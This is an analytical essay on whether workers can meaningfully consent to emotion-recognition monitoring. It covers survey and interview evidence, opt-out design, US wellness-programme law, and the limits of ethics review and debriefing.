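For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers between June and October 2021. Six knew that their employers used software to infer how they felt. Three of these worked in customer service, and the others were a teacher, a healthcare aide and a research and development associate. The other nine workers imagined that the monitoring they already had, such as security cameras, could also detect emotions.

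Only one of the six mentioned that an employer had asked for consent. He worked in a call centre that wanted to analyse webcam recordings of its staff. He said everyone felt obliged to sign because they would otherwise lose their jobs, and that a colleague who didn't sign had to leave. If management did tell staff that they had to sign to keep their jobs, the request was coercive even by Nozick's narrow definition. The other five accounts are arguably more worrying for anyone who relies on consent, since they suggest that employers often don't ask.

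The interviews also help explain what people are protecting, which the researchers call "emotional privacy", meaning privacy over one's own emotions. Participants accepted that an employer could care how they came across to customers, but they objected to software that tried to work out what they actually felt. A social worker was content to answer staff surveys about her feelings because she could choose what to say. A schoolteacher didn't want her employer to know even that she was happy, so more accurate software would not answer her objection and might strengthen it.

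Some workers respond by hiding what they feel. The monitored teacher lowered her voice and controlled her face while teaching online so that the software would not pick up her disagreement with a lesson plan. About 30 of the people Corvite and colleagues surveyed expected to do something similar. One would fake a smile, and a disabled respondent expected looking normal to take so much energy that she would get less work done.

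Pressure to join a study is a problem for researchers as well as for workers, because it may spoil the data. Suppose 100 employees join a study of workplace stress, 30 of them only because they were afraid to refuse. If those 30 spend the day looking cheerful for the camera, only 70 of the recordings are useful, and the researchers cannot tell which ones.

Participants also described the kinds of harm other workers only feared. The teacher's employer coached staff who hadn't expressed themselves "the right way" and warned them that they might not be rehired. The healthcare aide had a colleague who hadn't yet told their employer she was pregnant. When the employer brought up her negative emotions and said she wasn't engaging warmly enough with patients, she felt forced to disclose the pregnancy. The employer later told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left.

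The most striking support for these fears came from a manager. She thought emotion readings would benefit her company by giving it "concrete data" to "build a case" against an employee it wanted to dismiss but had no documented reason to.

These are stories from a small number of people, and some are second-hand. The researchers did not hear from the pregnant colleague, her employer or the call-centre worker who left. They also relied on participants' answers to establish who was subject to emotion recognition, and employees can easily misunderstand what a monitoring tool does. The interviews make it plausible that such things happen, but we can't estimate from them how often.

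### Discomfort when consent is assumed

Roemmich and Andalibi's *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare* offers evidence on whether a proper consent procedure and a promise of confidentiality would remove most of these objections, as an employer might argue. Roemmich and Andalibi told respondents to assume that they had consented to the recording, for example through an employee consent form, and that the employer would share the information with nobody else unless a scenario said so. Respondents then rated their comfort from 0 to 100 in 56 short scenarios, half about an employer and half about a healthcare provider. The scenarios varied the type of data (face, or speech and text) and covered 14 purposes.

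Average comfort with emotion recognition at work was 32.5 in a sample of 300 people balanced to match the US population, and almost the same in a second sample of 385 people from minority groups. For healthcare providers, both averages were about 50. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 32 points, so some people were quite comfortable with emotion recognition at work. But the typical respondent was uncomfortable even after supposedly agreeing to it.

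The purpose of the monitoring made a modest difference. In the balanced sample, respondents were about six points more comfortable with software that inferred mental health only for groups than with software that inferred it for individuals. The most acceptable purpose at work was detecting whether employees might harm others, which works out at an average of roughly 38. The least acceptable was inferring individual employees' mental health, at roughly 28. Respondents also disliked facial analysis a little more than analysis of speech and text.

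One of the 14 purposes was sharing the information with academic researchers who study mental health. In the balanced sample, this scored about four points higher than giving the employer general insights into wellbeing, though in the minority sample the difference could have been chance. In healthcare, by contrast, respondents preferred that their doctors keep the information. Perhaps people would rather have a university see their emotions than their boss, but prefer a doctor to either. Academic research at work still averaged only about 35 out of 100, so academics who recruit through an employer shouldn't assume that their good purpose makes workers comfortable.

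Workers' trust in how an employer handles sensitive information mattered more than the purpose of the monitoring. In the balanced sample, each additional point of trust went with 0.54 more points of comfort, both on a scale of 0 to 100. Two workers who differ by 40 points in trust would therefore differ by about 22 points in comfort (0.54 × 40), more than twice the gap between the most and least acceptable purposes. The direction of cause is uncertain because the same people reported both attitudes in one sitting. Still, the result suggests that rewriting the purpose on a consent form will do little to reassure workers who distrust their employer.

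Every scenario assumed consent, so the study has no comparison that would show how much consent helps. Respondents also had to assume that the employer would keep their data indefinitely, which could account for some of the discomfort. Imagining that you have signed a form is also different from having made a free choice. Roemmich and Andalibi acknowledge that consent at work may be coercive and that this may have lowered the ratings.

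The scores show that people can easily imagine having signed a consent form for something they are uncomfortable with. An employer therefore can't take a signature as evidence that the worker is at ease.

This paper also draws on the same survey as the written answers that Corvite and colleagues analysed, so it does not separately confirm them. The survey ran from October 2021 to February 2022. Andalibi, of the University of Michigan, is an author of both papers, the interview study of monitored workers and the earlier patent study. Her group has done much of the best work on this question, but similar results from researchers with no connection to it would be reassuring.

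### Where workers see a benefit

In the same survey, almost a third of respondents thought emotion recognition could lead employers to offer more support, and 15.9% thought it could help catch health conditions early. One respondent thought software might detect an OCD relapse before he did, so he could act sooner. Others liked the idea of getting help without raising a stigmatised subject themselves. Several added a condition, such as "used responsibly" or "if employers are fair".

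The people most at risk from the technology are not always the most opposed to it. In the balanced sample, people receiving treatment for a mental illness were about six points more comfortable with workplace emotion recognition than people with no such illness, after Roemmich and Andalibi adjusted for other characteristics. In the minority sample, Black respondents were about seven points more comfortable than white respondents, even though researchers have found that some of this software misreads Black faces. The first difference did not appear in the minority sample, so neither result is strong evidence by itself. But they are a reason not to assume that vulnerable workers all want the same protection.

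The most favourable evidence comes from people who had used the technology. Piispanen and Rousi (2024), in *Emotion AI in Workplace Environments*, interviewed 11 people at a Finnish research institute about working in an environment with emotion AI. They found that employees viewed wellbeing monitoring positively when they felt the benefits first-hand. Even people who knew who was collecting the data and how the technology worked still had concerns. Piispanen and Rousi think employers can reduce these concerns with sound policies, transparency and open communication.

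The sample is small, but only slightly smaller than those in the two American interview studies. Unlike most of the American evidence, it also draws on participants' experience. The focus groups could judge Amellio only by its promised benefits, and people are reasonably sceptical of promises from an employer. Someone whose stress chart has helped her notice a bad week has better grounds for an opinion than they did.

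Staff at a research institute, however, may be unusually sympathetic to data collection and may know the people doing it. Using a tool can also give people more confidence in it than it deserves, as seems to have happened in the one-day trial by Kaur and colleagues. If people approve of a system after using it, that is therefore better evidence that they like it than that it works.

The Finnish and American findings may be more compatible than they look. If comfort depends heavily on trust, staff who know who is collecting their data could welcome the same software that alarms a call-centre agent who has never met anyone responsible for it. Employers could then learn only a limited amount from the Finnish case, because copying the software and the transparency policy would not give them the trust.

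### Who is missing from these answers

Studies of monitored workplaces tend to miss the people who left. Suppose 30 of an employer's 100 staff object to a new monitoring system, and 15 of them resign over it. A researcher who then interviews the remaining 85 will find 15 who object. Opposition will seem to have fallen from 30% to about 18%, even though nobody changed their mind.

People who stay may also keep quiet. The call-centre worker told Roemmich and colleagues that everyone complained about the emotion tracking, but only face to face, so that the company would have no digital record. His boss sometimes overheard and remained neutral. An official staff survey at that call centre might well have found little opposition. The researchers avoided part of this problem by recruiting through Reddit, Prolific and Facebook instead of through employers. Their ethics board also let them omit the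 usual consent paperwork, which could have linked participants' names to the study.

Most of the American answers date from 2021 and 2022, before chatbots made AI familiar to most people, and attitudes may have shifted in either direction since. Workers in countries with stronger or weaker employment protection might also answer differently, but eleven people in Finland are too few to show whether they do.

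Workers who rate their comfort at 32 might still willingly accept a real app. People often say they care about privacy and then give their data away for a small convenience, which researchers call the privacy paradox. Corvite and colleagues cite research suggesting that people mostly act as they say they would in hypothetical scenarios, but accept that nobody can be sure with a technology this new.

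Counting signed consent forms would not show whether workers accept emotion monitoring, because an employee may sign to protect her job. Signing contradicts her stated discomfort only if she was free to refuse.

A better test would measure how many workers sign when refusing is safer. An employer could offer the same app to two similar groups of 100 staff, telling one group that managers will see who joins and the other that managers won't. If 90 people signed in the first group and 60 in the second, about 30 of the 90 signatures would have depended on managers seeing who joined. None of the studies above made this comparison or followed what happened to workers who refused. The clearest report of a real refusal comes from the call centre, but it leaves unclear whether the colleague who wouldn't sign resigned or was fired.

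## Does a right to opt out make consent voluntary?

A right to opt out helps only if it covers the monitoring that worries the worker and she can use it without being worse off for it. Many opt-outs don't cover that monitoring, because people use the term "opt-out" for four different things.

### Four things called opting out

In a hypothetical open-plan office, a ceiling camera films the staff, software turns their faces into emotion scores, managers get a weekly report, and a university receives a copy of the scores. A worker could refuse any of these steps.

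| What she refuses | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| Recording | This camera gets nothing on her, though her laptop may still track her |
| Emotion inference | The camera films her, and the employer could run the software on the stored video later |
| Management use | The software scores her, and she has to trust her manager not to look |
| Research use | The software scores her, and her manager reads the result |

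If an employee can refuse only the research, her working day doesn't change. In *WELD*, the Chinese dataset of workplace emotions, staff could opt out of "the research component", but the company's filming of their faces was part of the office routine. Research is also a use that Roemmich and Andalibi's respondents seemed to mind slightly less than some of the employer's own uses.

A researcher who didn't install the cameras can only offer staff a way out of her own study. She can therefore claim, at most, that they agreed to let her copy the scores. Their agreement doesn't justify the employer's collecting them.

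### Why few people refuse

Under an opt-out rule, anyone who does nothing is included. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a systematic review of 15 studies on reusing health records for research, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the studies that used opt-in, an average of 84% of people agreed. In the only study that relied on opt-out alone, 96.8% stayed in. These were different studies of different people, and patients deciding about their records don't have a manager waiting for the answer, so there is no reason to expect the same gap in an office.

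At work, the default also affects how easily a manager can identify the workers who object. Suppose that in a company of 100 people, 50 want to join a monitoring scheme, 20 object, and 30 never answer. Opt-in produces 50 participants and opt-out produces 80. If a manager sees a list of non-participants under opt-in, it has 50 names, and he can't tell the 20 objectors from the 30 who didn't answer. Under opt-out, the list contains only the 20 objectors. Since refusing can make a worker look disloyal or troubled, opt-in may protect workers more by hiding who objected than by reducing the number monitored.

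In a small team, it's easy to identify who opted out. If four people out of five have joined, a manager can find out who didn't with one casual question at lunch. With some devices, the manager doesn't even need to ask. Humanyze, whose sensors several British employers have tried, puts them on a lanyard around the neck, according to IT Pro's *Workplace monitoring*, so anyone in the room can see who isn't wearing one. A participant in Chowdhary and colleagues' focus groups thought managers shouldn't know who had signed up, because that knowledge can change what people in a workplace consider normal.

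Refusing may also mean giving up something the worker wants. Some losses are unavoidable, since a stress chart can't be made without the worker's data. But the employer chooses to reserve benefits such as an extra day off or cheaper health insurance for workers who join.

Most schemes treat a yes as lasting but ask again after a no. If a reluctant worker has a 10% chance of giving in each time, and the app asks her once a month, the chance that she is still out after a year is 0.9 to the power of 12, or 28%, even if her opinion of the app never changes. One focus-group participant compared repeated requests to cookie banners, which people end up accepting or rejecting without thought because they see so many. But some participants wanted services to remind them, years later, what they had agreed to. An employer can address both concerns by sending reminders to people who joined and not asking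 again those who refused.

### Taking back what the employer already has

A worker who joins and later changes her mind has a further problem, because deleting her video does not delete what was made from it. The video will already have been turned into scores, the scores will have gone into a team average, and someone may have used them to train a model.

Removing an employee's score from a group average can reveal it. Suppose ten people have an average stress score of 40. One of them withdraws and asks for her score to be deleted, and the next report gives an average of 36 for the other nine over the same period. Her manager can then work out her score: 10 × 40 − 9 × 36 = 76.

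Models are harder to correct. Each training example slightly changes a very large set of numbers, so an engineer could not find her face in one place in the finished model and delete it. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without her records. An employer might do that for its own model if it had promised to, but a company or laboratory that has already downloaded a copy of the data may never learn that she withdrew.

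### The shared-camera problem

A worker with her own webcam can opt out by leaving it off, but if one camera covers a whole room, the system may have to identify her before it can exclude her.

1. The software finds every face in the picture, including hers.
2. It converts each face into a list of numbers that works like a fingerprint.
3. It compares each list with stored lists for the people who refused.
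4. When it finds a match, it discards that face before estimating any emotion.

To avoid emotion recognition, then, she has to give her employer a faceprint and let the camera scan for her face all day, which she may reasonably find worse.

The employer could instead store faceprints only for people who agreed, and discard every face that doesn't match one. The software would still have to measure the face of an employee who refused, but only for a moment, and it wouldn't need to keep anything. Failures to recognise a face would also do less harm. Suppose the software samples each face every ten seconds, or 2,880 times in an eight-hour day, and fails to recognise a known face 1% of the time. With a list of refusers, it would record about 29 readings of her face a day, whereas with a list of participants, the same failure rate would lose about 29 readings from someone who had agreed to give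 them. The remaining danger is a false match, which would file her expression under a colleague's name.

Low-tech solutions have their own drawbacks. If the employer moves refusers to desks outside the camera's view, anyone can tell who they are from where they sit. If it switches the camera off, one person has overruled everyone who wanted it on. For an optional service, that veto seems acceptable, because those who want the service can use their own webcams.

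Declining to wear a microphone may not keep an employee's conversations from being measured. The Humanyze tracker measures whom its wearer talks to and how often the wearer interrupts, and a colleague who declines to wear one still has to talk to people who do.

### The American dispute over wellness penalties

American courts have been arguing for a decade about how much an employer can charge people for refusing before their agreement stops being voluntary, though over health screening rather than emotion recognition. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) generally forbids employers to require medical examinations unless the job justifies them. It makes an exception for "voluntary" examinations in an employee health programme but doesn't define the word, as the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois noted in *Diment v. Quad/Graphics, Inc* (2024).

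The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA in workplaces, defined "voluntary" strictly in its 2000 guidance. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the agency considered a programme voluntary only if the employer neither required people to join nor penalised those who didn't.

A federal court in Wisconsin was much more lenient. EEOC's *Wisconsin Court Rejects Employer's Argument* (2016) describes the case of Wendy Schobert, whose employer, Orion Energy Systems, allegedly made her choose between taking medical tests and paying her entire health insurance premium. The judge held that her decision was voluntary because "a hard choice is not the same as no choice," as quoted by the law firm Haynes Boone. That is true, but the same reasoning would apply to a worker whose boss tells her to sign or lose her job, and few people would call her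 signature voluntary.

Also in 2016, the EEOC replaced its strict test with a rule that let employers offer a discount, or impose a penalty, of up to 30% of the cost of insuring the employee alone. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, sued, and Judge John Bates ruled in August 2017 that the agency had not properly explained its choice. The EEOC had wanted to match the 30% limit in HIPAA, the health-insurance law. But according to the law firm Constangy, Bates found that HIPAA's limit is meant to stop insurers from discriminating against people in poor health and has no bearing on whether someone takes part willingly.

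In his second opinion in *AARP v. United States Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2017), Judge Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia repeated that the agency had no "concrete data, studies, or analysis" to support any particular threshold. He objected that it had picked a figure without evidence about when money starts to override a person's wishes, but he did not say what percentage would be lawful. He struck down the incentive rules, effective January 2019, after learning that the EEOC did not expect a replacement to apply before 2021.

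Nobody has replaced the old rules, which the EEOC withdrew in December 2018, according to HR Dive. The EEOC proposed new limits on incentives in January 2021 and then suspended them, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. Employees have therefore challenged individual programmes in court. Thomson Reuters' *Court Allows GINA Claims to Proceed Against Wellness Program Sponsor* covers a case against the city of Chicago, and AARP (2022) describes one against Yale University.

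| Employer | Price of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| City of Chicago | $50 a month, or $600 a year | A judge let the claim go ahead in 2022 |
| Yale University | $25 a week, or $1,300 a year | Yale settled, kept the programme and dropped the fee |
| Quad/Graphics | $34.81 a week for one plaintiff, or about $1,810 a year | A judge let the claim go ahead in 2024 |

In both cases that went ahead, the judges treated voluntariness as a question of fact, so it depends on evidence about the particular programme. Barnes & Thornburg describes the Quad/Graphics case as still active.

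In August 2026 the federal Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury restated the 30% limit for programmes that reward health results and a 50% limit for those aimed at tobacco (*FAQs about Affordable Care Act and Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act*, 2026). These are the insurance-law limits that Bates had already found irrelevant to voluntariness, so they don't establish that an employer may charge refusers 30%. The law firm Ogletree Deakins also points out that the guidance doesn't bind the courts.

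The Quad/Graphics dispute also shows how hard it is to say what counts as a penalty. The two plaintiffs paid the lowest premium during a grace period, then the ordinary one when they declined the screening. One plaintiff's weekly premium rose from $15.11 to $48.97. The company calls the lower figure a discount, and the plaintiffs call the difference a punishment. Philosophers have the same argument about whether a proposal is an offer or a threat, and here the employer sets both premiums. Barnes & Thornburg thinks the label doesn't settle the legal question, which seems right, since the employee pays the same amount either way.

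Some emotion recognition could fall under these rules. The EEOC's *Using Wearable Technologies Under Federal Employment Discrimination Laws* (2024) mentions smart glasses and helmets that detect emotions, and warns that employers who use wearables to collect information on physical or mental conditions may be conducting medical examinations. A stress-sensing wristband in a wellness programme could plausibly count as a medical examination, but software that rates how friendly a call-centre agent sounds probably wouldn't.

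Even a generous reading of the ADA, however, would leave out much of the pressure. The office worker who feared for her $60,000 job faced an expected loss of $1,200 if she refused, about two-thirds of the surcharge in the Quad/Graphics case. Lawyers can argue over the surcharge because it appears on a payslip, but her fear of dismissal isn't recorded anywhere and would remain even if the employer abolished every fee.

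### What does 90% participation mean?

IT Pro reported that Deloitte, a high-street bank, a retailer and parts of Britain's National Health Service were trying out the Humanyze trackers. The devices log movement and location and estimate stress from the tone of a conversation, without recording the words. Nobody had to wear one, and the company said that 90% of workers had chosen to.

Chris Brauer of Goldsmiths, a college in London, told IT Pro that employees tend to be very enthusiastic about trials of wearables. Pam Cowburn of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital privacy, replied that staff may agree because they fear discrimination if they don't. The 90% uptake fits both accounts. Out of 100 people, 90 might have liked the idea, or 50 might have liked it while another 40 were afraid to be seen without the device. At that rate, a team of ten has on average one member who doesn't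 wear the device, and the rest of the team knows who it is.

Better data could distinguish between the two explanations. The most direct test is still to compare sign-up rates when managers can see who joins with rates when they can't. If that isn't possible, an employer could let participants privately pause the device while it still looks switched on. If 90 people joined and 40 of them paused it for most of the week, the 90 sign-ups would be much weaker evidence of enthusiasm.

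Knowing who signed would also help. If nearly all staff on probation joined but far fewer of those with secure jobs did, pressure becomes more likely, although newer staff may also be younger and more interested in new technology. Sign-up rates by team could show whether people joined because their manager was keen. Someone could also ask workers who have left whether they want their data deleted, because they have less reason to please their old employer.

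What happened to the refusers is the most important information and probably the hardest to interpret. Suppose that a fifth of all staff win a promotion over the next two years, and that none of the ten refusers does. This could be retaliation, but even if each refuser had the same 20% chance as everyone else, there would be an 11% chance that none of them would be promoted (0.8 to the power of 10). When very few people refuse, it is hard for anyone to prove whether refusing was safe.

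### What a meaningful refusal would need

The first requirement is opt-in consent, so that silence counts as a no. One focus-group participant asked for this. Opt-in can shrink a sample and skew it towards willing people, but the 84% average in the health-record studies suggests that participation can stay high. A sample full of people who felt unable to refuse is also skewed, since some of them will perform for the camera.

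Managers also must not learn who refused, whether from a lanyard, a seating plan or a report on a team of five. If participants pay lower insurance premiums, someone in payroll has to know who joined. An employer that wants to hide refusals therefore has to give up most financial rewards for joining.

That fits well with a third requirement, equal benefits. Anything that doesn't depend on the data, such as a day off, should go to everyone. A stress chart does depend on the data, but the employer can offer an alternative of similar value. One participant suggested a $500 allowance that each worker could spend on her health however she chose, without the employer finding out how. She could use it to buy her own stress tracker and keep her employer out of the data.

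Fourth, workers must be able to enforce a ban on retaliation. In the Orion case, Schobert lost her argument about voluntariness, but the court found enough of a factual dispute to plan a trial over whether the company had fired her for opposing the programme. She had at least objected openly, and the ADA covered the tests. The EEOC's fact sheet describes extra surveillance of employees who assert their rights under discrimination law as a possible violation, but a worker who simply turns down a webcam app may not be asserting any such right. Such a worker would also have trouble proving why her manager passed her over. Under a stronger rule, an employer would have to justify any dismissal or demotion that came within, say, a year of a refusal the manager knew about. The drawback is that a worker who expects to lose her job for good reasons could refuse just to gain protection.

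Finally, withdrawal has to cover the scores, averages and models made from the recordings, as well as the recordings themselves. Since nobody can recall a published dataset or easily retrain every model, the honest course is to hold new data back for a fixed period, while it can still be removed completely, and to tell participants when that period ends. Some participants in the focus groups also wanted employers to erase everything when a worker leaves, which would be a sensible default for data she gave because she worked there.

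These five conditions would make it much safer to refuse. They would not stop a worker from agreeing because she wants to please a manager she likes, or because the rest of her team agreed. She also can't check that her refusal is hidden, so if she distrusts her employer, she may still act as if it can find out. And an employer that finds the conditions too burdensome might make the monitoring compulsory where the law allows.

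The safeguards would also help some workers more than others. Suppose they persuade everyone that refusing carries a 0.5% risk of losing their job instead of 2%. The worker on $60,000, who values her privacy at $500, would now refuse. A colleague on a sponsored visa, with $300,000 at stake, still faces an expected loss of $1,500 and will sign if she also values her privacy at $500.

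## Do ethics review and debriefing make up for weak consent?

An ethics committee has to approve most university studies of people, and researchers who hide something from participants generally have to explain it afterwards in a debriefing. Both safeguards can improve a study of workers' emotions, but the committee often has no authority over the employer's own monitoring, and a debriefing comes too late to relieve the pressure to take part.

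### What the ethics codes ask for

Research ethicists call a relationship "dependent" if it can pressure someone into joining a study. Employment is an obvious example, though the main ethics codes cover it unevenly.

The 1979 Belmont Report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces in *Read the Belmont Report*, says unjustifiable pressure usually occurs when people in authority urge someone to do something, especially if they could punish her. That is close to a description of the manager who hopes everyone will join. The report also says researchers should justify their choice of participants and not pick people because they are convenient or easy to manipulate. A study of stress in call centres needs call-centre workers, but a researcher who only needs thousands of hours of video of faces to train a model could pay strangers, so he has less justification for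 recruiting through an employer.

The Common Rule (45 CFR 46) is the American regulation built on these principles. Its current text, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), requires researchers to seek consent in a way that minimises possible coercion or undue influence. The institutional review board (IRB), as Americans call an ethics committee, must also check for extra safeguards when participants are likely to be vulnerable to either, such as children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making, and people who are economically or educationally disadvantaged. Employees are not listed, but these groups are only examples, so a board can still protect employees if it notices the problem itself.

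The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, is more concrete. If a potential participant depends on the physician running the study, a qualified person outside that relationship must seek the consent. The 2024 revision applies this to other researchers as well as physicians. Read literally, however, the rule covers only dependence on the researcher. A professor who recruits at an insurance company has no power over its staff, so she could comply while seeking their consent herself, even though the person they are worried about is their manager. The same paragraph also covers people who "may consent under duress", but this would help employees only if someone recognised the duress.

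Of these codes, only the *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), names workers. It lists "workers in settings where research studies are conducted" among people who may agree to take part because they hope for preferential treatment or fear retaliation. Researchers must explain in their protocol how they will keep such people from being conscripted. Researchers may also need an institution's permission to recruit there, but that permission never replaces each person's own consent.

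CIOMS has also become firmer about who should ask for consent. In 2002 it wanted committees to consider using a neutral third party, and by 2016 this had become the default for dependent relationships. But its guidelines cover health-related research, and a study of how moods spread among programmers might not qualify.

### How independent is the person who asks?

The best analysis of this remedy concerns patients whose own doctors recruit them. Dekking, van der Graaf and van Delden (2014), in *Strengths and weaknesses of guideline approaches to safeguard voluntary informed consent*, screened 20 ethics guidelines, eight of which never mentioned this problem. The guidelines that offered a remedy took two approaches. One is to have an independent person, such as a research nurse, obtain consent. The other is to tell patients clearly that they may refuse or withdraw without losing anything.

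The independent person may not be very independent. Research nurses often have recruitment targets, and sometimes their jobs depend on meeting them. Patients may also see the nurse as part of the doctor's team. A consultant an employer hires to run a wellbeing study could easily have both problems.

A more serious weakness is that the doctor usually finds out what the patient decided, because he has to know which treatment to give. Dekking and colleagues conclude that some patients will therefore still consent against their wishes. This problem is easier to avoid in a workplace study, because a manager can run a team without knowing who joined a study of its moods. The independent recruiter could therefore ask employees for consent and also keep their answers from the manager.

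Telling people about their rights has limits too. Dekking and colleagues cite a study of participants in an HIV trial in Haiti. The participants understood the details well, including that joining was voluntary, but 11% gave answers that suggested their consent was involuntary. One such answer was that a volunteer commits irreversibly to staying in the trial. An employee who signs a form from HR could also believe they can't withdraw.

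They propose combining the two approaches and letting patients bring a trained counsellor who has no part in the study. They also warn against treating every influence as improper, because some patients prefer to hear about a study from a doctor they trust. This point applies only partly to work, because a doctor is supposed to act in the patient's interest, while a manager has no comparable duty to put an employee's interests ahead of the company's.

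### What the committee never sees

An ethics committee can improve only the studies submitted to it. In the United States, the same emotion readings may get close scrutiny or none, depending on who collects them and why.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment under the Common Rule |
|---|---|
| A university team with a federal grant installs cameras and studies identifiable workers | An IRB reviews the study |
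| The team receives scores from the employer's cameras and cannot readily tell whose they are | Exempt, or not research on "human subjects" at all |
| The employer uses identifiable scores to decide on promotions | No review |

Scrutiny falls from the top of the table to the bottom, while the danger to a worker's career probably rises.

The last row follows from two definitions in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Research means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and a company deciding whom to promote isn't trying to produce that. A company that does seek such knowledge is covered only if a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates the work. There are exceptions. Some universities apply the rule to all their research, and Maryland law extends it to research in the state.

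The case in the middle row depends on what counts as private. One part of the definition covers behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect that nobody is recording. An employee who has been told about a camera can't expect that while working under it, so her employer's notice may weaken her claim to protection as a research subject. Another part covers information that someone provides for a specific purpose and expects to stay out of public view, which might still protect her. Even then, research on existing data can be exempt if the researcher records nothing that readily identifies people, doesn't contact them and doesn't try to work out who they are.

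Psychologists have a similar exception. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, they may do without consent in studies of job or organisational effectiveness if confidentiality is protected and there is no risk to anyone's employability. These are the right conditions, but a researcher usually has to take the employer's word that nobody's employability is at risk.

### Added risk and the monitoring beneath it

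Many of the lighter procedures are open only to research with minimal risk, which HHS defines as harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. The definition doesn't specify whose daily life. One more copy of the ratings looks trivial in an office where software already rates every face, but months of emotion readings look much less routine when compared with an ordinary person's day. A board that uses the monitored office as its baseline gives the most heavily monitored workers the weakest protection.

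Boards must also consider only the risks that the research itself creates. The cameras in *WELD* were already part of the office routine, and the researcher who published the dataset obtained an exemption on similar grounds. He concedes, however, that no ethics review fully resolves the power imbalance.

It seems reasonable for an ethics board to count only the risk that a study adds. Suppose an employer's emotion software leads it to treat two in every 100 staff unfairly each year. A university wants a copy of the scores, and the copy adds a one-in-1,000 chance that a leak will harm any given worker. For 100 staff, the board counts the 0.1 expected cases of harm from a leak and ignores the two cases of unfair treatment, because rejecting the study would not prevent them.

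But suppose the company would have dropped the software after a year, and keeps it for three because the university wants a longer series of data. The study has then caused two extra years of monitoring and about four more cases of unfair treatment, which is 40 times the harm the board considered. Publishing such analyses also gives the original surveillance some legitimacy, as the *WELD* paper acknowledges.

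Boards could deal with much of this by asking the employer what monitoring it would do if the study did not go ahead. If the employer would start, extend or keep any monitoring for the researchers' sake, the board should treat that monitoring as part of the study. A board can't order a company to switch off its cameras, but it can refuse to let the university use the recordings, which removes one reason to keep the cameras on.

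### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

The best-known dispute over these gaps began in June 2014, when Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published an experiment on 689,003 of its users. They tested whether emotions spread through a social network without face-to-face contact.

For one week in January 2012, software classified posts as positive or negative by their words and left some of them out of users' news feeds. It reduced positive posts for some users and negative posts for others. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out on a given viewing, depending on the user. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The effect was tiny, at roughly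 one word in a thousand.

Nobody asked these users whether they wanted to take part. The paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy, when they opened an account, as informed consent. Journalists later found that the policy had not mentioned research until about four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its IRB did not need to review the project because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. The journal then published an expression of concern. Its editor accepted that a private company did not have to follow the Common Rule, but worried that Facebook's practices had not been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

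Full review might not have stopped the experiment. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued that an IRB could properly have approved it without ordinary consent, since the risk was small and telling users beforehand would have spoiled the result. But the board might have insisted on telling them afterwards. Users learned of the experiment from the news, if at all, and could not tell whether they had been in it.

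A Facebook user who was angry about the experiment could close her account, but an employee angry about a similar experiment on her company's chat system would have to consider whether acting on her anger was worth risking her salary.

### Why researchers debrief people

Debriefing developed largely because psychologists deceived people. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, volunteers believed that they were giving another man painful electric shocks. They needed to be told afterwards that the man was an actor and had not been hurt. Researchers still use debriefing to reveal a deception, explain the reasons for it and deal with any distress. The main ethics codes now set different conditions for debriefing.

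| Code | When researchers may hide something | When they must explain | Can participants withdraw their data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belmont Report | It is truly necessary, and no hidden risk is more than minimal | Afterwards, when appropriate | No specific right |
| Common Rule waiver | Risk is minimal, and the study is impracticable otherwise | Afterwards, "whenever appropriate" | No specific right |
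| American Psychological Association | The study has significant value, no honest method is feasible, and researchers expect no pain or severe distress | Preferably straight after taking part, and at the latest when data collection ends | Yes |
| CIOMS | Risk is minimal, the study has social value, and no other method would work | Before the researchers analyse the results, if they withheld information | Yes, with rare exceptions |

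The American rule also requires that a waiver of consent not harm participants' rights and welfare. This condition appears in an older version of the rule, reproduced in Privacy Security Academy's *HHS requirements for human subject informed consents* (2022). The current version keeps it and adds that researchers who use identifiable information must show they could not practicably do the research without it.

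Some American studies that involve deception avoid full ethics review. According to Ohio University's *Exempt Categories revised Common Rule 2019* (2019), harmless behavioural experiments, such as having people solve puzzles under different levels of noise, can be exempt. If they involve deception, participants must first agree to take part knowing that they may be misled. A company that secretly analysed its staff's faces could not qualify for this exemption, because the staff would not have agreed to be misled.

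### Does debriefing work?

People can go on believing something false even after being told exactly how they came to believe it. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from invented ones. They told some participants that they had done very well and others that they had done badly, then explained that the feedback was fake and unrelated to their performance. Participants who had been told they did well still tended to rate themselves as better at the task than those who had been told they did badly.

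In a second experiment, observers who watched the feedback and the debriefing also kept much of their first impression of the participant. A longer debriefing, in which the experimenters explained how a first impression can outlast the evidence for it, generally corrected the participants' false beliefs about themselves.

Cathy McFarland and colleagues found in 2007 that a simpler debriefing largely removed the false beliefs. They told people that the test itself was bogus, as well as the score. Someone told only that her score was invented may still assume that the test is real and that she would do about as well on it.

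In the one-day webcam trial by Kaur and colleagues, workers trusted their charts far more than their diaries justified. Besides correcting a few labels, a researcher debriefing them should therefore explain how badly the tool performed overall and warn them that the chart may still seem convincing.

The evidence on distress is more encouraging. Milgram surveyed his participants after sending them a report on the experiments. About 84% said they were glad to have taken part, and about 1% said they were sorry. Smith and Richardson (1983) asked 464 psychology students about experiments they had been in. Deceived students rated the experience more favourably than the others did, and good debriefing seemed to remove most of the ill effects.

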